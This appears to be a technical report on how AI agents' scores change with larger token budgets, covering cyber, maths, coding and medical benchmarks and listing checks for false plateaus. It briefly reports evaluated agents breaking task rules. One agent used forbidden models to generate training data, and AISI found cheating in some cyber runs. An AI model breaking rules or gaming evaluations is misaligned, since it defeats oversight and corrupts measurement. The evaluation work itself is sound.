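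Once the agent solves all 20 hard tasks in every run, its score stays at 90% at any larger budget. A reader who sees only the average might mistake the missing 10% for the model's limit.

Counting the tasks that the agent always, sometimes and never solves helps show where a larger token budget could improve its score. If it sometimes solves 20 tasks, a larger budget may still make it more reliable on them. If it always solves 90 and never solves 10, more tokens can help only with those 10, and the tester needs to find out whether they can be solved at all. A task is solvable if another model or a person has solved it, or if it has a reference solution that still works.

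### Choosing the hard tasks

The way a tester picks the hard tasks can create or hide a rise in the score. The worst method is to pick the tasks that a model failed at a low budget and then retest it on them at a high one. Its low-budget score is then 0% by definition, so any success at the high budget looks like a rise.

Luck alone can make the rise look large. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and tokens beyond the first 10 million make no difference. The tester runs each task once at 10 million tokens, and about ten runs fail. The tester then reruns only the failed tasks at 100 million tokens, and about five succeed. The score on those ten tasks seems to have risen from 0% to 50%.

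The remedy is to select the tasks with one set of runs and measure the success rate at both budgets with another. Fresh runs of the ten tasks would succeed about half the time at both 10 million and 100 million tokens. Selecting tasks that the model solved at the high budget also biases the comparison, because it guarantees a score of 100% at that budget.

How long a task takes people is a fairer basis for judging its difficulty, because it doesn't depend on any model's results and the longest tasks tend to need the most tokens. But it is only a rough guide to what is hard for models. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. The times can also be unreliable. In its May post, AISI reported that it had timed experts on just over a third of its CTF tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

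A tester can also use difficulty tiers that the test's builders defined in advance. AISI's expert tier worked well for this in April 2026, when Mythos Preview's success rate of 73% left room for improvement. But such a tier can become too easy, and the next model's success rate may leave no room for improvement.

The tester could instead select tasks using other models' results, for example by taking every task that an earlier model solved in fewer than half its runs. This selection will be imperfect because different tasks are hard for different models. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The tester should also leave the earlier model out of any comparison on the selected tasks, because some of them will have been selected due to unlucky runs rather than real weaknesses.

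A subset can also be too hard, and a score stuck near 0% is as uninformative as one stuck at 100%. The most useful tasks are those the agent sometimes solves at the smaller budget, plus a few harder ones it may begin to solve with more tokens. The subset should include enough tasks that no single one dominates the score, since in a subset of six each task is worth about 17 percentage points. To avoid choosing whichever subset gives the more interesting curve, the tester should fix the list before looking at the results and also publish the curve for the whole suite.

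### AISI's longest CTF tasks

Even the longest tasks in the CTF suite can quickly become too easy. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Under a 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run under the same cap, and solved the sixth in every run once AISI removed the cap.

On these six tasks, Mythos Preview's curve is flat from 2.5 million tokens onwards because it already scores 100%. GPT-5.5 could gain at most 17 points from a larger budget, all on one task. AISI concluded that its tasks were too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer work.

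Yet McFadyen and colleagues found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 50 million tokens on the full CTF suite. The late gains almost certainly came from tasks that take people less than eight hours, because the model had solved the longest tasks with a twentieth of the budget. A tester who had selected hard tasks only by how long they take people would have reported a plateau while the model was still improving on other tasks.

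It is worth checking which tasks produced the late successes before choosing a subset. Using the same runs to choose the tasks and measure the rise would be circular, so the tester can use one model's late successes to choose tasks for testing another, or make new runs.

### ExploitBench before and after a rebuild

A test can also be too easy because the model has seen the answers. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 78.5%, according to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026).

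The flaws were already public, so OpenAI worried that they might have been in the model's training data. Prior exposure would affect the whole performance curve as well as the final score. A model that has already learned how an attack works needs few tokens to reproduce it, so its curve would rise early and then flatten, much as it would if the tasks were very short.

OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's review of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol with far fewer output tokens, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

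The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the 61-point drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public could help separate the two explanations, provided it can exploit some flaws from each set. The new score is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 flaws. If repeated runs on the same flaw usually give the same result, the score's 95% interval extends about 21 points either way.

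The rebuilt test is far more useful for studying large budgets, though, because Astra's 39% leaves plenty of room for improvement, while no budget could raise a score of 100%. noze similarly takes the perfect score as a sign that the test is exhausted, not that the model's ability is unlimited.

Newer tests may soon become too easy as well. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on evaluations that "are saturated in months", though their builders expected them to be challenging for years.

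### FrontierCyber's difficulty tiers

Irregular's FrontierCyber sets challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular sorts the challenges into four tiers of predicted difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, of 226 challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
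| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The tiers are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a tester who picked the Hard tier to study Sol would have got challenges that were no harder for it than the Easy ones.

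The Medium and Hard tiers are best for studying token budgets with Astra, because its scores there can rise or fall a long way. Its Easy score can still rise as well. Both models score zero on the Elite tier, so we can't use it to measure the effect of the budget unless a larger budget produces a first success. The reason for the zeros is unclear. The Elite challenges use real products with no planted flaws, so some may have no solution that an attacker could find.

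The tiers alone also can't show whether either model has plateaued, since Irregular reports one success rate per tier and no curve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does not explain how Irregular calculated that rate, but in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* it is the best-performing scaffold's rate.

Grouping tasks by skill can be as informative as grouping them by difficulty. Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 shorter tasks in three areas. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52% against Sol's 51%. A larger budget can't raise Astra's scores in the first two areas, so it could raise the overall average only by improving the evasion score. If the evasion score also stayed flat at larger budgets, the ease of the other tasks could not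 explain why.

### Zero Energy

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the AISI range with no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run except one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The network's design had passed a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The median times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

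| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The costs roughly indicate the token budget. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, 50 million tokens would cost the invented agent from earlier sections about $73 with caching, so $429 would buy about 290 million. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same prices, its median of $168 corresponds to about 115 million. Real agents reread and write in different proportions, so either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, AISI probably allowed well over the 100 million tokens it used for The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra might have failed most of its runs with only 100 million.

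On a single task with a yes-or-no score, the performance curve for the two Astra models climbs from 0% to 100% and then has to stay there. The flat part at the top shows only that they had finished the task. The timing of the rise is more informative. With a limit of five hours, all three models would have scored 0%, since even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. With a limit of 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half its runs and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. Without the time limit, the two have the same score, so whether the newer model looks better depends on the limit.

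Sol's curve is flat at zero, which is much harder to interpret because Sol may have been unable to do some necessary step or may have been making slow progress when its runs ended. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If AISI made 12 attempts with Sol, as it did with each of the other models, the true success rate at that budget could still be as high as 22%, even though every attempt failed.

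A record of partial progress, like the steps of The Last Ones, would show whether Sol was still getting further into the network when its runs ended.

The difference between Sol and the Astra models is too large to be luck. But it doesn't show how much better the newer models are in general, because a modest improvement at one bottleneck could take a model from always failing to reliably succeeding. A series of increasingly difficult ranges would show whether ability rises gradually or in jumps. It would also help show whether performance plateaus, since a model is more likely to have partial success on some of the ranges.

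A configuration error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended, by giving the models more access to the internal systems at the start. They still had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The error probably reduced the number of tokens the Astra models needed, and they might not have succeeded every time without it. There were also no defenders watching, who might have ended a long run early. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Until then, the times and costs apply only to an attacker who already has some access to the network.

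## Checking whether the test setup caused the plateau

Even on hard but solvable tasks, a score can stop rising because of how the tester runs the agent. The setup may end runs early, give the agent no sign that its answer is wrong, let its history fill with irrelevant text, or use the whole budget on one attempt that went wrong near the start. Most of these problems leave traces in the logs, and a tester can usually confirm them by changing one setting and rerunning some of the tasks.

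### Runs that end before the cap

A performance curve extends to the token cap even if almost no run reached it. Suppose the cap is 5 million tokens. An agent answers a Humanity's Last Exam question with "12", checks its work and gives the same answer twice more, and the scaffold then ends the run at 60,000 tokens. If the answer is wrong, the run still counts as a failure at 5 million tokens, although the agent never used the other 4.94 million.

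In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, most failed runs ended because the scaffold stopped the agent for repeating an answer. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine it or try a substantially different approach. If the agent gave at least three answers in a row that GPT-4o-mini judged equivalent, the scaffold ended the run. On most tests, running a command between answers reset the count. On FrontierMath it didn't, so an agent could do a lot of new calculation, arrive at the same answer and still lose the rest of its budget.

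McFadyen and colleagues report that 92% to 100% of unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because of repeated answers. Those percentages match the figures for all runs without correctness feedback, including runs that had already found the right answer and kept giving it. With feedback, a fully correct answer ended the run, so failures can be counted separately, as the table shows for all five tests.

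| Test (runs with feedback) | Unsolved runs that ended on a repeated answer | Most that a higher cap alone could add |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 86% | 5.0 points |
| HealthBench | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% | 4.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 99% | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 61% | 13.2 points |

The last column shows the share of all runs that used up their tokens without solving the task. Raising only the cap can improve the score only through these runs, because every other run would end as before. On SWE-Bench Pro, they made up about 9 of 3,000 runs, so even an unlimited budget could not have raised the average score by more than 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, by contrast, the cap stopped more than a third of the unsolved runs.

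The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro therefore shows that the models stopped searching. It is weak evidence that they would have failed with more tokens, because they rarely used the extra tokens. But the stopping rule explains only part of the plateau. The scaffold asked for a different approach each time, and a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer after that prompt has a real weakness.

To find out how much the rule mattered, a tester can resume a random sample of the stopped runs and tell the agent to drop its repeated answer and start from a different idea. In runs without feedback, the sample has to include runs whose answer was right, because if only failed runs got the instruction, the agent could infer from it that its answer was wrong.

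Time limits on single commands are easier to overlook. In the same study, the scaffold cut off any command that ran for more than 180 seconds, and answers on FrontierMath had to be short programs that finished within 30 seconds. An agent whose method needs a single ten-minute computation would fail under these rules no matter how many tokens it had. Evaluators can check for this by logging timeouts for each task.

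### Agents that quit early or run out of time

Many agents stop on their own before any rule ends the run. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test, such as grade-school mathematics. It covered 28 combinations of small model and test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and GPT-5.2, one of the best performers, also left part of its time unused.

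With the same scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher, but they may also have been better in other ways. Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. Agents given one hour scored about 10% to 12%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Opus 4.5 levelled off at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours.

They then tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. A tester who saw only the scores at 10 and 20 hours might have concluded that extra time didn't help, even though the agents often hadn't used it.

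A ten-hour run also uses fewer tokens than its length suggests, because much of the time is spent waiting for training to finish. At its default setting, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used only about a million tokens per run. A plateau over hours on this test is therefore weak evidence about what happens with budgets of tens of millions of tokens.

An earlier study, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, saying either that they were done or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. A second version removed the agents' option to end the run and added instructions to work in small steps.

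| Model | Could stop early | Had to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The score for o1 nearly doubled, so early stopping or the old instructions had been lowering it, but Claude's score fell. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better, and they expect Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed only the option to stop. Because they changed the instructions at the same time as they removed that option, neither result shows the effect of persistence alone.

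They also let o1 work for 36 hours. On four of the papers, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, while the human researchers started slowly and overtook it after about a day. This plateau is better evidence of a limit in the model, since o1 had plenty of time and could not stop early. But it applies only to o1, a 2024 model, in that scaffold.

Some tests barely give the agent a chance to work. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by joelbkr and a colleague at METR, gives WeirdML as an example. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Each might take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour, while agents spend a few dollars at most. In the regular version, a model submits code up to five times, gets feedback after each of the first four attempts, and keeps its best score.

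The benchmark's creator later tested models on an agentic version of WeirdML, where they can explore the training data, run experiments on a graphics processor and use up to 20 million tokens per task before submitting. They still have only five submissions. Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 points and reached 87.9%, while GPT-5.5 gained 3.3 points and reached 88.3%. The best scores that any model has achieved on each of the 17 tasks average 92.3%. The agents rarely beat those records, but they came close to them much more consistently.

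Opus 4.7's gain is large enough to show that the regular test understated the model's ability. GPT-5.5's smaller gain is less certain, because its two runs through the tasks differed by 1.7 points. The results don't show how much the tokens contributed, because the scaffold changed too. On several tasks, some agents also got around the 120-second limit on running submitted code by training a model beforehand and pasting the finished weights into the submission, which the rules allowed. To isolate the effect of tokens, a tester would have to run the agentic version with different token caps, such as 1 million and 20 million.

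### What the agent learns about its answers

An agent may stop working on a problem if it isn't told that its answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues measured this effect by comparing runs with and without correctness feedback. Without feedback, the scaffold replied only that it had saved the answer. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned.

The table shows how much the success rate rose from the agent's first answer to the best result after all its later answers. A HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores at least 0.38, the median.

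| Test | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Only the differences on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were statistically significant. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4 levelled off before the cap of 5 million tokens without feedback, but was still improving at the cap with feedback. The model and the questions were the same, so the missing feedback seems to have caused the plateau. This evidence is weak, however, because with 500 runs per condition, two late successes are enough to take a curve over the threshold for growth.

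Part of the gain may come from eliminating wrong answers. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 20, an agent that is told whether each guess is correct can eventually find it without understanding the problem. Short answers leave some room for this strategy even without multiple-choice questions. Agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. This is consistent with repeated guessing, but also with an agent that keeps having better ideas.

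Whether to give feedback depends on what the test is meant to represent. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as running code, a formal proof or a tool's output. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, so the feedback in AISI's cyber tests is reasonable. A programmer can run a project's existing tests but normally has no access to the hidden tests that decide the score on SWE-Bench Pro. A doctor doesn't receive a score, such as 14 out of 20 points, after giving advice.

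If the curve is flat without feedback and rises with it, the model can improve its answers but fails to detect when they need improving. The flat curve is then the relevant one for someone who will use the model without a checker, and the rising curve is the one to use when assessing what an attacker could do. If both curves are flat, lack of feedback isn't the cause of the plateau.

### Long histories

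An agent's history can also hurt its performance. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* using General AgentBench, a collection of 496 tasks from seven existing tests of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The agent sees the tools for every kind of task at once, as a general-purpose assistant might. The tool descriptions alone take up nearly 64,000 tokens.

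To study long runs, Li and colleagues set a series of budgets and made the agent continue until it reached each one. Whenever it tried to stop, the scaffold replaced that action with an instruction to keep working. The agent started over for each budget. They tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, but for some combinations of model and task type they were unstable or fell from the start.

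These budgets limit the length of the history that the agent reads at each step, up to about 128,000 tokens, while the budgets elsewhere in this report limit the total tokens it uses during the run. The invented agent from the first section adds 1,000 tokens at each step. If it started with 64,000 tokens of tool descriptions, it would reach 128,000 after 64 steps, having read about 6 million tokens in total.

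Li and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see why scores fell. The agent's answers to many of them switched back and forth between right and wrong as the budget grew. The researchers attribute this partly to the growing history, which interfered with the agent's original reasoning and led it to abandon correct answers. They also attribute it to chance, because each budget had its own fresh run and an agent may take a different path every time.

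Their design makes it hard to distinguish harm from a long history from chance variation between runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at every budget, two fresh runs will disagree half the time, even if a long history does no harm. A fall in the average score over many tasks is better evidence of harm. The most direct evidence would come from saving the agent's answer at several points within one run and counting how often it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, which revealed such losses on HealthBench, comes close.

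Li and colleagues also propose a statistical definition of a plateau. For each step up in budget, they calculate the average gain per task, *d*, and a lower confidence limit for it:

*C* = *d* − *z* × *SE*

Here *SE* is the standard error, estimated by resampling tasks, and *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit. The plateau begins at the budget after which no increase yields a gain with a lower limit above zero. For Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, the gains from 64,000 to 80,000 tokens, then to 96,000 and then to 112,000 all had lower limits above zero. The lower limit for the step to 128,000 was −4.5 points, so the plateau began at 112,000.

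Comparing the same tasks at both budgets makes this test more sensitive than comparing two separate averages. But the test counts any gain that isn't statistically significant as a plateau. With fewer tasks, the standard error grows, so the lower limit drops below zero sooner and the model appears to level off earlier. A tester should also report the upper limit, because if it is 5 points, the model may well have been improving.

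Li and colleagues tested whether better management of the history would remove these plateaus. They tried two alternatives on two models, in coding and tool use. In one, the agent summarised its progress before each new turn. In the other, GPT-5 checked the agent's work and the agent revised it. Both raised the scores, but the curves still levelled off or fell. Li and colleagues conclude that the plateau is an inherent limit of long runs.

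That conclusion goes further than the evidence. General AgentBench left out methods that compress the history, on the grounds that these shrink the context instead of adding compute. In their cyber tests, McFadyen and colleagues compacted the history at 130,000 tokens, about where the General AgentBench budgets end. General AgentBench therefore shows what can happen as the first context window fills up, while the cyber tests show that newer models can keep making progress long after that if the scaffold compacts the history. Nobody has run the same models on the same tasks with and without compaction.

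Compaction may itself lower scores. Rank and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max at medium and high reasoning effort. High effort used almost twice as many tokens but scored 17.2%, compared with 19.7% for medium, and they suspect that more frequent compaction was the cause. Scores varied too much between runs to be sure, and with GPT-5.3 Codex, high effort scored better than medium even though it used 2.8 times as many tokens.

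One of their transcripts shows this more clearly. About two and a half hours into a run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data. Several hours and many failed attempts later, it used them for that purpose without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context.

A tester can look for such losses by marking every compaction in the log and checking what the agent does next. If the agent often repeats earlier work, the summaries are leaving out too much. The tester can also rerun some tasks with a higher or lower compaction threshold and the same cap to see whether the plateau moves.

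### Changing the scaffold

In a February note, METR (2026) checked whether its scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR had already tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes one action at a time. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the highest-rated one.

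The specialised tools made no significant difference to either model's time horizon. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, since the curve for Opus 4.5 had not clearly levelled off by the cap of 8 million. Raising the cap to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon. The agents could see how many tokens they had left, and METR points out that an agent running short may hurry to submit its work, which produces a sudden rise just before the cap. If that happened here, the agents were reacting to the cap, and the rise would have appeared just before any other cap too. So when agents can see their budget, a late rise doesn't prove that more tokens would help.

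Reading transcripts turned up other problems. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, noted that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that telling models not to give up early might moderately improve results.

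The scaffold mattered far more on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. The OpenCode score is barely above the 7.5% that the untrained models score. But Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode. Rank and colleagues ran the OpenCode versions only once, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 12-point gap is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

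METR's result is therefore good evidence about two models on METR's tasks, but it may not hold for other tests. A tester who finds a plateau should try at least one quite different scaffold, preferably the one the model's developer provides.

### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared serial with parallel compute by giving the agent the same total budget either as one run or as ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each. The ten runs count as a success if any of them solves the task.

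| Test | One run at the full cap | Ten runs sharing the cap | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one | Tokens per short run at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 | 22,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
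| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

Short runs help only if each has enough tokens to make progress. A few thousand tokens are enough to answer a medical question, but an agent changing a large software project needs a few million before a second attempt is worth more than continuing the first. The 2.8-point difference on FrontierMath is a third of one problem, so it could easily be due to chance.

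A single run and ten fresh starts have the same total token allowance but probably don't use the same number of tokens. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all unsolved runs ended because of repeated answers, so a single run often left most of its budget unused. Each of the ten runs can continue until its answers repeat, so together they may use several times as many tokens. Fresh starts may therefore do better partly because the stopping rule leaves less of their budget unused.

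On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from ten runs. The trend was strongest on TerminalBench, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between release date and gain, and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro, at −0.33. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

Two things likely explain why newer models gain less from splitting the token budget across several runs. First, they recover better from mistakes and make more use of a long run, so shortening each run hurts them more. If a problem takes 4 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will all fail. Second, they solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for extra attempts to solve.

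RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research engineering tasks, shows that a plateau can depend on whether an agent makes one long attempt or several shorter ones. The researchers expected the curves for models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flatten quickly. According to joelbkr, the score from a single attempt typically levels off when plotted against the logarithm of time, but the best score across attempts kept rising as more were added. A simple scaffold could achieve the same rise by periodically restarting the agent and keeping its best solution. The plateau in a single attempt was therefore not a limit on what the model could achieve in the same total time.

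Starting new runs can also stop helping. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, every run will find much the same ones, and the best of 100 runs may be little better than the best of ten. A plateau in both long runs and repeated runs is much stronger evidence of a limit in the model than a plateau in long runs alone. McFadyen and colleagues didn't compare long runs with repeated runs on the cyber tests, where doing so would be especially useful because real attackers can often start again.

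### Picking the best attempt

The best of ten attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. On RE-Bench, the agent can usually see its score as it works, so it can keep the highest-scoring attempt. Li and colleagues tested what happens without such a score. Going from one attempt to four made the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt about 1.5 times as large. But when the models had to choose among their own attempts, their results fell well short of that and sometimes got worse with more attempts. GPT-5 generally chose no better when used as an outside judge.

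A noisy score creates the opposite problem, because the attempt with the highest score may just be the luckiest. In July, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time varies a little between runs of the same program. The best-so-far curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 rose as the models tried more ideas, but when METR measured their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting program. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but smaller than their curves showed.

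To estimate the size of this effect, suppose training takes 85 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second, and an agent tries changes that make no difference. The fastest of 10 measurements will be about 0.8 seconds below the average, and the fastest of 100 about 1.3 seconds below. The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, so it looks like steady progress on a logarithmic axis.

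Grading noise may also have inflated the HealthBench result. McFadyen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with those of two stronger models, on answers where the stronger models roughly agreed. GPT-4o-mini graded 17% of the answers at least 0.2 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and about as many at least 0.2 too low. They argue that such errors cancel out on average, but this doesn't hold when a task counts as solved if any of ten runs scores high enough, because one generous grade can be enough. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten answers would be graded that much too high 84% of the time. Errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but the gain of 28 points probably still overstates the value of fresh starts on this test.

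The remedy is to choose the best attempt using one set of measurements and report its score from a separate set. For timed programs, this means rerunning the chosen version several times. For graded answers, a different and preferably stronger grader should score the answer that the agent or selection method picked.

### The checks in order

The first checks are the easiest because they need only existing logs. For later checks, the tester should change one setting at a time and use the same tasks for each comparison.

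1. Count how each run ended. If few failed runs reached the cap, raising it will add almost nothing, and the tester should look at what stopped the others.
2. Look for step limits, timeouts on single commands and correct answers that the scoring program rejected. Fix these and rerun the affected tasks.
3. Read a sample of failed runs that ended early. Continue some of them without the option to stop, and leave the other instructions as they were.
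4. If a real user or attacker could check the answers, repeat some tasks with correctness feedback.
5. Compare answers from early and late in the same run to see whether the agent lost correct ones. Then change the compaction threshold.
6. Try a different scaffold with the same cap, and read some transcripts to make sure that it works properly.
7. Divide the budget among several fresh runs. If the best one does better than a single long run, confirm its score with a new measurement.
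8. Check the successes as well, because rule-breaking solutions can create false gains: AISI found rule-breaking in about 8% to 14% of cyber test runs across five models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.
9. If the curve is still flat, and the remaining tasks are solvable and numerous enough to reveal a gain, treat the plateau as a limit of the model with the methods tried, and list those methods next to the score.

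## Comparing cyber with software, mathematics, medicine and other domains

All ten models that AISI ran on its CTF suite were still improving at 50 million tokens. Results outside cybersecurity vary much more. For five other tests, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and their own larger cap.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested cap | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase | Models at the cap |
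|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 | The two oldest had levelled off, and newer ones were mostly still improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 | Five of six had levelled off without feedback, four of six with it |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 | All six were still improving |
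| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | All six had levelled off by 16,000 |

Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, where they are points of partial credit out of 100. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. Because some budgets rose much more than others, the fifth column shows the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. For example, the cap on Humanity's Last Exam is 78 times the usual budget, or about 1.9 tenfold increases.

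McFadyen and colleagues describe the figure after the ± as variation across models but don't define it. It is probably the standard deviation, which shows how much the models differ from one another. It can't be a standard error, because on FrontierMath without correctness feedback it was 12.8, larger than the mean gain of 11.4. A performance curve never falls, so no model's gain can be negative, and the standard error of non-negative numbers is never larger than their mean. Three models that gained 2 points and three that gained 22 would give almost the same result as FrontierMath's 11.7 ± 11.0, although no model would have gained close to 12.

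The ± also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks. This uncertainty is greatest for FrontierMath, where one of the twelve problems could account for 8.3 of the 11.7 points.

### Tests whose usual budget is already large

Average gains in software engineering look small because testers already give software agents large budgets, so the comparison starts high on the curve. These averages alone therefore don't show that scores level off early. Over the short stretch between the top of TerminalBench's usual range and its cap, scores rose at a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, faster than on Humanity's Last Exam and not far below the rate on FrontierMath.

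The starting point of 7.3 million tokens is also too high for most TerminalBench tasks, because it corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is probably much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7 million. Measured from that budget, the gain would have been much larger than 1.3 points.

AISI's summary of the same work gives figures that seem to contradict the table. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (5 million for Humanity's Last Exam) improved performance by about 25% on the two software tests and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. AISI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

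The 22% increase on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens must be relative, because scores rose by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points between 1 and 10 million tokens and ended at 62.5%, so they started at about 50.8% and the relative increase was 23%.

If the 25% for software is also relative, the two sources are consistent. Both software tests ended at about 66% to 67%, so a 25% relative increase means they started at about 53% and gained roughly 13 points. Most of that gain came below the top of the usual range, so the table doesn't include it. On this reading, software gained about as much as FrontierMath between 1 and 10 million tokens.

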